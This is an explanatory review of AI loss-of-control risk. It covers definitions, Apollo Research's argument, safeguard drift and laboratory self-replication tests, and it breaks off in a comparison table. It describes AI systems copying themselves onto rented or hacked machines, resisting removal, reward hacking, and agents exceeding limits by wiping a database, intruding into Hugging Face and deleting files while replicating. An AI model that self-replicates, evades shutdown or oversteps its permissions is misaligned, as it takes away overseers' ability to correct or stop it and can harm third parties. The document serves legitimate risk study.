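# AI systems that malfunction and become self-sufficient: the threat and how plausible it is

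## The argument and the conditions it needs

An old worry about artificial intelligence is that a system could fail technically, keep running without its operators' consent, and endanger people. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised concerns of this kind. The danger comes from a fault that people fail to correct in time, even if nobody intends harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely this is. Some think it plausible that the outcome could be as bad as human extinction. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

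Suppose a hosting company puts an AI system in charge of keeping its servers online and gives it an account for renting extra machines. In training, the system instead learned to keep its own monitoring program online, which until now has meant keeping the servers online too. During earlier outages, it kept that program running by placing copies of itself on rented machines. When the company decides to retire the system, engineers switch off the original, but the copies keep running. They rent new machines whenever a provider closes an account, and they free capacity by shutting down other customers' programs, including one that dispatches ambulances.

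### What an agent runs on

An AI *model* is a program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data. Its *weights* are the numbers, adjusted during training, that record the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. An *agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, so that it can take many actions in a row to complete a task.

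A model's weights do nothing until a computer runs them, so an agent needs computers, usually with specialised chips, and electricity to power and cool them. Someone has to own or pay for those machines, so the agent also depends on money or on an account in good standing. It needs upkeep too, because chips and disks fail, passwords expire and software needs updates. The operator supplies all of this while the agent works for them. An agent that runs without consent has to keep using the operator's resources unnoticed or find others.

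### Malfunction and loss of control

An AI system *malfunctions* when it does something its makers and operators did not intend. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, divides malfunctions into two kinds. In *misalignment*, the system pursues goals other than the intended ones. In a *pure malfunction*, the system fails without pursuing a wrong goal, for example because of a software fault or an unforeseen response to rare input. The paper's example comes from the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When users asked about one very rare string of letters, the model explained the word "distribute" instead.

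Misalignment can start when an AI system is rewarded for the wrong thing. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, but no better at finding correct answers. A closely related problem is *reward hacking*, where a system gets a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

The same report sorts the risks of AI by their source into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control under malfunctions, next to fabricated facts and flawed code. In malicious use, a person intends the harm. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from wide adoption and can arise even if every system works as it should. Loss of control mostly starts with a system acting against the intentions of the people responsible for it. It doesn't fit perfectly under malfunctions, because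 the report also includes the possibility that someone might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide the risks differently, into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and say that accidents make all three worse. Stix and colleagues reject the idea that solving alignment would end the problem, which is easy to assume when pure malfunction has no category of its own. They also argue that a malfunction of one kind or the other will eventually cause loss of control.

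Definitions of *loss of control* differ on whether people can regain control. Under the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for developers of general-purpose AI, the term covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss need not be permanent. Bengio and colleagues require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding system that wiped an entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The incident meets the European definition but falls well short of the stricter one, because people regained control easily.

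Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, since disruption is enough. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant. In the hosting example, the engineers have lost control of their agent and the ambulance service has lost control of its work, but the firms that own the rented machines could still turn them off. Requiring the loss to be permanent seems too strict for this threat, because a system that runs uncontrolled for a month can kill people and then stop. It is more useful to define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and to treat its duration separately.

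### Five conditions

The argument holds only if the same system meets five conditions: it malfunctions, has access, keeps running, resists removal, and causes serious harm. If any one is missing, something may still go badly wrong, but it will be a different problem.

If a system keeps running after an attempt to shut it down and there has been no *malfunction*, it does so because somebody asked it to. That could be just as dangerous, but it is a crime or an act of war, and the remedies start with the person who asked. Stix and colleagues treat malfunction as necessary but not sufficient for loss of control, so the circumstances around the fault matter a great deal.

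*Access* means the tools, accounts and permissions through which a system can affect the world. A customer-service chatbot with a serious fault gives customers bad answers. The same fault in an agent that can run code and create cloud accounts can have much wider effects. Stix and colleagues distinguish being able to reach a resource from being permitted to use it (an agent may be able to read a social media site but have no permission to post there), and they recommend limiting both to what the task requires. Without access, a malfunctioning system can only produce bad output, unless that output persuades someone to grant it more access. A system can also gain access that no one granted, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they intruded into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

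*Continued running* means that the system keeps running past the point at which its operators would have stopped it. Most agents stop by themselves when they finish the task or run out of budget. A fault within a single run can still wreck a database, but once the run ends, people only have to repair the damage, with no running agent to track down. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet operate alone for long enough to cause loss of control, because they lost track of their progress on longer tasks. They also noted that the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such judgements go out of date quickly.

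*Resistance to removal* is a system's ability to keep running once people try to stop it. This need not involve any struggle. A system can be hard to remove because it has copies in many places, because nobody can locate it, or because it runs a service people depend on too much to switch off. Without this resistance, the episode ends when someone revokes a password or unplugs a machine, and the harm depends mostly on how long people took to notice the problem.

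The last condition is *serious harm*. A stray program might survive for years on stolen computing time and cost its victims little more than the electricity. The severity depends heavily on what the system can access, and power grids, financial systems and cloud platforms are the obvious worries. Stix and colleagues divide outcomes into three levels. "Deviation" is harm below roughly $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapt from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control means events as final as human extinction. They plot 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. But they use the same economic estimate for both, so their chart can't show a program that is hard to stop but does almost nothing, or one that is devastating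 but brief. Both cases are possible, and the argument requires a system that is both hard to stop and seriously harmful.

The five conditions are clearly not independent, so the chance that all of them hold is not the product of their separate probabilities. That product would be about 3% if each condition had an even chance. The skill that lets an agent rent one machine also helps it replace a machine that a provider takes away, and operators have reason to give their most capable agents the widest access. The right calculation multiplies the chance of a malfunction by the chance of access given that malfunction, and so on through the remaining conditions. The later factors could be much larger than they look in isolation.

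### Three degrees of self-sufficiency

How long a system could last, and what it could do in the meantime, depends on where its hardware and power come from.

*Hosted self-sufficiency* is the least demanding form. The system keeps running on its operator's machines because nobody notices it or manages to stop it, and the operator keeps paying the bills. Such a system could sabotage the operator's work, destroy or leak data, and damage anything the operator's network reaches, which is a lot if the operator is an electricity company. The operator still has access to the machines, so the harm has to happen before the operator finds the system or while the operator fails to act.

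A system with *economic self-sufficiency* runs on machines it pays for or takes, but still depends on the human economy for power, chips and repair. No single owner can switch it off, so it has time to commit sustained fraud, launch repeated cyberattacks, or manipulate people who can do physical work for it. Its dependence somewhat limits the harm it can do, because bringing down the power grid would also shut down the system.

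*Physical self-sufficiency* means that a system could keep its hardware and power running without human help, including making repairs and manufacturing new chips. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) describes a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, and considers it plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra said AI systems would probably need to be self-sufficient to wipe out humanity entirely. Cotra also expected weaker milestones to matter more for policy, such as how many people are needed to sustain a given number of AIs.

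The requirement makes sense for a system whose plans depend on outliving people. It is less reassuring about a system that misjudges its own dependence or has no plans at all. A system that was simply malfunctioning while in control of something lethal would not hold back to protect its power supply. A system with hosted or economic self-sufficiency could also, at least in principle, cause many deaths short of extinction.

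### Why a faulty system might keep itself going

None of this explains why a fault would lead a system to stay on. The usual answer goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a robot that takes whichever actions lead to the most success at chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so plans that prevent this score better by its own measure than plans that allow it. Plans that gain it extra computing time, energy and matter, or copies on other machines, also score better because they allow more or better chess. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal, and it doesn't require the robot to fear death.

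Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this into a small mathematical model. The world consists of *n* regions, region *i* is in some state *s*ᵢ, and the agent's total score is the sum U₁(*s*₁) + … + Uₙ(*s*ₙ). At each step the agent uses resources to take actions, which change the regions and may yield more resources. It picks the sequence of actions with the highest final score. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, so that Uᵢ is constant, and can exploit it using only idle resources that it will eventually recover, as solar panels eventually generate the energy used to make them. Adding this to the plan cannot lower the score, and it raises the score whenever the resources gained make a better action possible elsewhere. The agent's indifference to a region therefore does not protect it, even if people live there.

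Waser had objected that cooperation and trade also serve almost any goal, and Tipler that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. The agent in the model does trade, but only while trading serves its goal better than taking. For a system of modest powers, trading may well be the better option, since renting a server is less risky than seizing one. That weakens the case for expecting theft, but the system would still have an incentive to stay on. The larger weakness is that the model's agent finds the best of all possible plans and has a fixed score for every final state of the world. Deployed agents are much messier, so the result describes a pressure on very capable planners but is little guide to how strongly that pressure would affect any particular product.

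The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, describes a route that begins with something closer to a fault. A system that has to work out how to reach a goal forms subgoals, which its makers may never have considered. It might discover that it can cheat to maximise its reward. Keeping the reward coming may then become its dominant goal and far outweigh instructions to avoid harm. Anyone who could switch the system off would then be an obstacle. Omohundro thought this depended on how designers state the goal. A chess robot would be open to such cheating if it maximised the number in its win counter rather than actual wins. Bengio concedes that harm is not certain and that safe methods may yet be found, but answers that nobody has them so far and that a large gap in power could magnify a slight misalignment.

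The argument concerns faults that leave a system's competence intact but change the goal it pursues. Most software faults just make a program crash, freeze or print nonsense, and a random error is unlikely to leave it able to rent servers and evade engineers. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and navigated competently to the old spot. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires, through some mutation, the goal of burning books, and so uses whatever skill it had in finding them to destroy them.

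This reply is stronger for misalignment than for pure malfunction. The coin agent was only a toy system, but it still had a goal, and a goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. A model that explains "distribute" when someone asks about another word has also stayed fluent, but its error gives it no reason to keep running or avoid correction. A pure malfunction can last if something outside the fault sustains it, such as an automatic restart or an inattentive operator. To cause active resistance, it would probably have to garble the instructions of a capable agent, which would then skillfully pursue the garbled version, and the malfunction would have become misalignment.

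## Apollo Research's case that a malfunction will eventually cause loss of control

In the third chapter of *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue that either misalignment or a pure malfunction could cause loss of control, and that society is very unlikely to avoid it forever. Misalignment seems the bigger worry, because a pure malfunction gives an AI system no reason of its own to resist its operators. Stix and colleagues expect AI systems to become more capable, and expect economic and strategic pressure to lead people to give these systems wider access and more important work. In their model, society then enters a "state of vulnerability", where a system could cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong with it, and a malfunction eventually triggers that loss. The model is theoretical, and they give no probabilities for any scenario.

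### How bad an event has to be

To find out what other researchers mean by loss of control, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios. They plotted the only 12 with enough detail for a cost estimate by severity and persistence. *Severity* depends on how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* depends on how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to halt the damage already under way. For instance, switching off a system that had released a pathogen would not end the epidemic.

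Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, which makes them "strict" loss of control. The other eight are "bounded". In one of these, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically until people take the systems offline. The least costly scenario on the chart costs about $30 billion, so none falls below the $1.4 billion limit for a "deviation". An example of a deviation is OpenAI's Operator agent buying something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

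Stix and colleagues infer that deviations should not count as loss of control. Perhaps few researchers bother to write a detailed scenario about an unwanted purchase. Excluding deviations makes their conclusion much more ambitious, because it would then mean that a malfunction will eventually cause at least a national disaster.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a later Apollo report (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), describes a series of incidents in 2026 as the first real cases of bounded loss of control. All of them began with agents that AI companies were using internally. The report's definition of "bounded" covers events that *could* do great damage, a looser test than requiring $1.4 billion in actual losses.

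### How society becomes vulnerable

The premise that capabilities will grow has held up well so far. Pistillo and colleagues put the current doubling time at roughly four months. The premise about pressure is harder to test, but they cite some evidence from AI companies. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work led by AI rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them.

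Apollo Research explains the pressure to reduce human involvement with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose AI does 90% of a project almost instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual pace. The project can then go at most ten times as fast. Halving the human part to 5% raises the limit to 20 times, so the fewer human steps remain, the more speed a company gains by removing another. Anthropic has reported that sessions of its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and a company in a race has an obvious reason to cut that wait.

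This is good evidence about AI companies, which are probably the keenest users of their own products. It is weaker evidence about electricity companies or hospitals, where a damaging failure could lead managers to withdraw AI systems' access. Even at AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model.

Stix and colleagues would resist the pressure by limiting a system's *deployment context* (where it works and what it does there), its *affordances* (the resources it can reach) and its *permissions* (what it may do with those resources). The context matters because a military system that transcribes archive documents, for example, is much less worrying than one that helps choose targets. Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as high-stakes settings, and they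 would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits. Before granting an affordance, a company should consider every action the affordance would make possible.

Apollo Research expects this advice to work for a while and then become less effective, because tight limits also make a system less useful. People might then create the state of vulnerability by putting a capable system in a sensitive role with broad access, or a system might get around its limits and gain that access on its own.

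### Why solving alignment would not be enough

Stix and colleagues think that solving the alignment problem would not rule out loss of control, because pure malfunctions could still trigger it. Their example is a string of letters that led GPT-2 and GPT-3 to explain the word "distribute". Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and this string was a token so rare that the models had never really used it. Hardly anyone would have thought to test for this malfunction.

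Engineers tend to discover faults like this only after they happen. To be sure of avoiding loss of control, a developer would have to show in advance that no such fault will appear during a system's whole working life. The developer would have to show this again whenever the system's abilities, surroundings or permissions change. Apollo Research concludes that unless the chance of a catalyst is zero, "every deployment is a roll of the dice".

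Stix and colleagues are surely right that nobody can prove the absence of unknown faults, which is also true of ordinary software. But their example shows only that strange faults exist, and they don't describe the steps that would lead from a wrong definition to a $1.4 billion disaster. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) traces such steps, but only for a system that is misaligned and hides it. The claim that alignment is not enough therefore depends on malfunction, the route to loss of control that Apollo has worked out in the least detail.

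The route is easier to imagine for a system that directly controls dangerous equipment. A garbled reading could lead it to open the wrong valve or shut down the wrong power line, and the damage might spread before anyone could react. That would be a serious accident, possibly a very serious one, but the AI system would not keep running against its operators' wishes unless something else kept it going.

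### What the definition already assumes

Stix and colleagues define a state of vulnerability as one in which a sufficiently capable system has, or could get for itself, enough resources, access and permissions to cause loss of control when a catalyst appears. They call these conditions "sufficient to trigger" loss of control, so once society is in this state, a malfunction leads to loss of control by definition. This leaves open whether any real system will ever fit the definition.

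Whether a system fits this description depends on which malfunctions count as catalysts. If *any* malfunction must be enough, a system fits only if even a garbled answer about a rare word would lead to disaster. It is hard to see why anyone would build such a system, or how it could run for a week without causing a disaster. If only *some* malfunction must be able to cause a disaster, many more systems might fit, and perhaps a few already do. But most of their malfunctions would be harmless enough to avoid disaster, and "eventually" could mean a very long time.

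Stix and colleagues seem to need the demanding reading of "state of vulnerability" to get from a malfunction to a disaster, and the looser one to make it likely that society becomes vulnerable in the first place. They use the looser wording in a shorter summary of their work, where they say that a single catalyst "could realistically trigger" loss of control. On that reading, the state of vulnerability usefully describes a dangerous situation but doesn't guarantee loss of control.

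The theory is also hard to test. Stix and colleagues call loss of control "suspended" if society is vulnerable but nothing has gone wrong yet, so a long period without incident would not count against the theory. They think it would be impossible to verify in advance that a vulnerable society was safe, and they apply the precautionary principle by assuming it isn't. That seems sensible for emergency planning, but it can't show how likely a disaster is.

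### A worked example

Some invented numbers help show what the conclusion depends on. Suppose that 100 AI systems are in use, that each has a 0.1% chance per year of a serious malfunction, and that they fail independently. Over ten years, or 1,000 system-years, the chance of at least one malfunction is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over a century it is almost 100%, which is why the claim that a malfunction will eventually happen sounds so convincing.

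Suppose that only 1 malfunction in 100 leads to lasting independence, meaning that the system keeps running and people fail to remove it. Each system then has a 0.001% chance of this per year, and the chance of at least one case in ten years is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. The table shows how much the ten-year chance changes with *q*, the share of malfunctions that lead to lasting independence.

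| Share of malfunctions that lead to lasting independence (*q*) | Ten-year chance with 100 systems | Ten-year chance with 10,000 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Every one | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The chance of a malfunction is the same throughout each column, so the figures within a column vary only with *q*. Stix and colleagues do not estimate *q*, and they list the likelihood of their scenarios as a question for future research. The demanding reading of their definition sets *q* to 1 for every vulnerable system, but the number of vulnerable systems is then unknown. The independent system would also have to do great harm to count as loss of control in their sense, which lowers all the figures in the table. But some malfunctions could do that much harm quickly, without lasting independence.

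Nobody else has a good estimate of *q* either. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual method fails. Analysts normally break a threat into steps, give each step a probability and combine them. This works fairly well for cyberattacks, where there is a standard list of steps and decades of records. For loss of control, there is no agreed list of steps and there are no catastrophic cases to count, and the tests of how AI systems tend to behave are still immature. The lack of catastrophes doesn't show that *q* is negligible. Even if *q* were 1 in 100, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no case of lasting independence in 300 serious malfunctions.

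Laboratory evidence could help, because a system would need particular abilities and tendencies to turn a malfunction into lasting independence. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight such properties. They judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They reached the same verdict on self-preservation, and found two studies of autonomous replication with conflicting results. None of the studies came close enough to real working conditions to settle much. The review covers models available up to mid-2025, which is a long time ago in this field. It also leaves out systems that are merely unpredictable, so it doesn't help estimate *q* for pure malfunctions, which could be far lower than for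 misalignment.

More systems would raise the risk. Pistillo and colleagues cite about 30,000 agents at work inside Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. If 30,000 systems failed independently of one another at the rates in the example, with *q* at 1 in 100, the ten-year chance of lasting independence would be about 95%. But those agents are copies of a small number of models, so many would share the same faults.

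Shared faults make a disaster no more likely, but potentially much larger. If all 100 systems in the example always failed together, the chance of any malfunction in ten years would drop from 63% to about 1%. The chance of lasting independence could not exceed that 1%, so it would be no higher than before. However, all 100 systems would fail on the same day, and staff who could deal with one runaway system might not cope with 100, so several could get loose at once.

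The claim that a malfunction will "eventually" cause loss of control also depends on the risk not falling quickly. If the chance of lasting independence were 1% in the first year and halved every year after that, the total chance would never reach 2%. Developers reduce the risk by fixing faults and improving their safeguards, but new models bring new faults, and the growing number of agents also increases the risk.

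Much of the practical advice holds even if disaster isn't practically inevitable. A 1% chance per decade would be alarming if the outcome were anywhere near the top of the severity scale, and limiting a system's access is a direct way to lower *q*.

### Faults in the whole system

*q* depends heavily on the people and equipment around an AI system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) studies these with a method from safety-critical industries. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) explains accidents, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is its technique for finding hazards. Both treat an operation as a loop in which a controller gives commands, an actuator carries them out on some process, and a sensor reports the results to the controller. People lose control when the process leaves its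 safe limits, and the cause can lie anywhere in the loop.

In the loop that Barrett and colleagues analyse, the controllers are people and the process contains an AI system. A command to shut the system down might never come, or come too late. The controllers might misjudge what the system can do, perhaps because an update has changed it. The sensor might give them false information, and a deceptive system could also cause this.

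Apollo Research gives the example of an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags possible bomb plots. Staff estimate the agent's error rate by checking samples of flagged and unflagged messages. If they get the rate wrong, they may keep using a failing agent, and it may miss a real plot. An apparently harmless change, such as a new keyword in its instructions, could also disrupt its judgement in ways nobody predicted. People could die as a result, even though the agent has no wrong goal and cannot survive on its own.

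One cause on Apollo Research's list strengthens the case that a malfunction alone could lead to loss of control. Controllers may know they should switch a system off but refuse because their organisation depends on it for revenue or essential services. A faulty system could then keep running for a long time without doing anything to protect itself. This is hosted self-sufficiency, and only people would be resisting the system's removal.

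Barrett and colleagues also describe how control decays when nothing has gone wrong for a while. Organisations become complacent, relax their rules and stop updating their picture of the system. Weaknesses build up until some event exposes several of them at once, and investigators who repair only the fault that set off the accident leave the others in place. This build-up resembles the state of vulnerability, but it is easier to investigate because an auditor can look for specific weaknesses before an accident. Stix and colleagues think loss of control is implausible without a malfunction, but in Barrett and colleagues' account a system can become unsafe even when every part works as designed.

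Barrett and colleagues studied only one simple kind of loop during normal operation. They left out groups of cooperating AI agents and systems that improve themselves. They don't know whether their method would work for AI much more capable than people, and they give no probabilities.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. They found that a command to stop the agent could easily arrive too late, because companies describe reviewing agents' sessions after the sessions finish. In the companies' published safety frameworks, they found someone with authority to expand an agent's deployment but nobody named with authority to cut it back. They also considered whether an agent could get data out through side effects of its ordinary work, but dropped this scenario as unrealistic given the safeguards they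 had assumed.

Their most important finding for *q* is that safeguards can weaken together, because the same policies affect the agent's restrictions, the review of its code and the monitoring of its activity. Under pressure to work faster, staff might add exceptions to the restrictions, spend less time on each review and switch off alarms that rarely catch anything. Each change can be reasonable on its own, but they all reduce the margin of safety.

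Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has four safeguards and each misses 1 malfunction in 10. If they fail independently, only 1 malfunction in 10,000 gets past all four. If they have drifted so far in the same direction that they all miss the same malfunctions, 1 in 10 gets through. Changing *q* from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 raises the ten-year risk for 100 systems from 0.01% to 9.5%, even though each safeguard still misses only 1 malfunction in 10. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they could not tell whether this drift is happening at any company. Finding out would require records that only the companies have, such as how many exceptions they have granted and how long their staff take to act on an alarm.

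## Laboratory tests of whether AI models can copy themselves

Switching off a faulty AI system achieves little if a copy is already running somewhere else. Copying is probably the most direct way for a malfunction to lead to lasting independence. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that an agent acquires resources, copies itself and copes with new problems. By late 2026, AI agents could complete some laboratory versions of the task from start to finish. But in every test with a high success rate, researchers told the agent to copy itself and removed obstacles that would matter a great deal outside the laboratory.

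### What self-copying takes

The agent first has to obtain the model's weights. This is trivial for an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published them for anyone to download. The weights of a *closed* model stay on the company's servers, and an agent built on one sends requests to those servers over the internet. If the agent copied its own code to another machine, the copy would still rely on the company to run the model.

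The agent then needs a machine, and renting one takes money and often an identity check. Next, the agent has to move the weights to the new machine, install supporting software, and start both the model and the *scaffold*, the program that connects the model to its tools. Finally, the copy has to keep running even if the machine restarts, bills go unpaid or the owner notices something odd.

An agent can install software by trial and error, since most mistakes produce error messages and nobody is working against it. To steal guarded weights or pass an identity check, it has to get past people who are trying to stop it. A test that covers only installation leaves out the steps where human defenders have the most influence.

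### Copying onto a prepared machine

The best-known results come from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested agents built on two open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion. They told each agent to replicate itself on the machine it was using, then left it alone. An attempt succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten attempts and Llama in five. Pan and colleagues left out closed models because any copy that relied on one would stop as soon as the company switched off its server.

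The agents had no step-by-step guide, and some attempts took more than 30 rounds of planning and action. But the weights and code were in a folder they could read, the hardware was ready, and they didn't have to pay for anything. The log of one successful attempt also contains reminders never to give up before finishing the task, so the persistence that impressed Pan and colleagues came partly from their own instructions.

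Some of the failures were basic. In three attempts, Llama didn't find a way to copy itself, for example because it didn't account for the copy needing a running model of its own. In another failed attempt, an agent shut down its own model while trying to fix a suspected conflict between programs.

In a follow-up study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave a harder task to 32 systems, each built on a different open-weight model. Each agent had to log in to a service that assigned it a second, isolated environment on the same physical server, move its files there, notice that the list of required software was incomplete, and start the copy. The researchers sent the copy a greeting to check that it responded.

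Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The highest success rate was 70%, and a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a decent personal computer, succeeded 30% of the time. The task description included the login details, so the systems did not have to find them.

With only ten attempts per system, a system that succeeds one time in ten would still fail every attempt about 35% of the time, so some of the other 21 systems may have had the ability too. Success rates rose with the models' general ability, with a correlation of about 0.69 with scores on LiveBench, a public test of language models. All the models came out between May 2024 and January 2025, so these results are best read as a minimum for what current systems can do on a similar task.

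Pan and colleagues also tested agents in target environments with missing software, occupied network connections or too little disk space. An agent built on Qwen still copied itself, and in the process it shut down other services on the target and deleted existing files. An agent like this could do serious damage without intending to, like the copies in the hosting example that shut down the ambulance dispatch program to free up capacity.

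### Guarded weights and identity checks

AI companies had reached more reassuring conclusions. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 in 2024, OpenAI tested o1 and o3-mini over the following months, and both found that their models could manage only a few of the key sub-tasks. Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' scaffolds failed to bring out the models' full ability. The Fudan scaffold made the model list what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead at every turn, which may well have helped.

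The tasks also differed. According to Pan and colleagues' own comparison, DeepMind's test involved an account with Google's cloud service and OpenAI's involved a Bitcoin wallet, while the Fudan agents received credentials for a local server. But the companies' tests were easier in one respect, because the agent only had to install a small public model rather than a working copy of itself.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers more of the process than the Fudan tests. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, test four abilities: obtaining resources, getting model weights out of where they are stored, setting up on new hardware, and staying there for long periods. The Institute tested five leading models and concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many parts of the process and were improving rapidly.

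The models tested in *RepliBench* could rent machines from cloud companies, write self-spreading programs, and extract model weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. These results only roughly fit the idea that human defences are harder to overcome than technical problems, because keeping a program running is largely a technical problem.

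Because the benchmark tests the steps separately, its results could overstate or understate an agent's ability to copy itself. An agent that succeeded at each of five steps 80% of the time, with independent failures, would complete all five only about a third of the time. But an agent may not need every step. If it can break into a machine, it doesn't have to pay for one or pass an identity check.

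In the third quarter of 2025, the AI Security Institute ran RepliBench on the five best-performing models of the time. Several of the abilities models need to copy themselves had improved, but the Institute stressed that the improvement was only in controlled, simplified environments.

### Spreading to vulnerable machines

In several 2026 tests, agents had to take over hardware instead of renting it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the research group Palisade told agents to break into other machines and set up a working copy there. The researchers had deliberately made all the targets exploitable, and they told the agents this in at least some of the experiments.

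According to an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026), success at the whole sequence rose within 12 months from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's leading models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. These models are closed, so an agent running on one reaches it over the internet and has no file of weights to copy. The rates are therefore good evidence that the models can break into weak machines and set up software on them, but they offer little evidence that a model could get its own weights out of a company.

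A *worm* is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to the next. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes one that ran open-weight models on the machines it took over, so it didn't need an AI company's servers. The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it gained control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them.

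A week of continued running is a much tougher test than a reply to a greeting. However, the researchers had deliberately made this network vulnerable too, and ordinary measures such as fixing security holes and isolating infected machines would still interrupt the worm's spread. The worm was also built to spread, so the experiment is closer to malicious use than to malfunction.

The newest results come from Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, studied whether AI could spread across cheap household electronics. They set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put an AI worm on one of them. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It reached seven in the other, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*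 (2026). The worm installed a separate model with 8 billion parameters, not a copy of GLM-5.2.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed the experiment as "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). These are fair objections to the idea that a self-spreading AI already exists, and Zhou and Freeman largely agree. They call the results an upper bound, and Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes them as admitting, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

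The experiments are more informative about installation, which can be awkward on unfamiliar hardware. In a separate test, a model with only 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Tests of a single agent starting from scratch could underestimate what a line of copies can do when they learn from one another's mistakes.

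Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made errors when combining them. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even if this projection is right, it means only that small models will be able to pass the same simplified tests.

### Why the success rates differ so much

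The tests differ mainly in what the researchers supplied and what they left to the agent.

| Test | Supplied by the researchers | Left to the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2024 | Weights and machine | Installing and starting a copy | Success in 5 of 10 and 9 of 10 attempts |
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | Weights, machine and login details | Logging in, moving files, installing and starting a copy | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once; best rate 70% |
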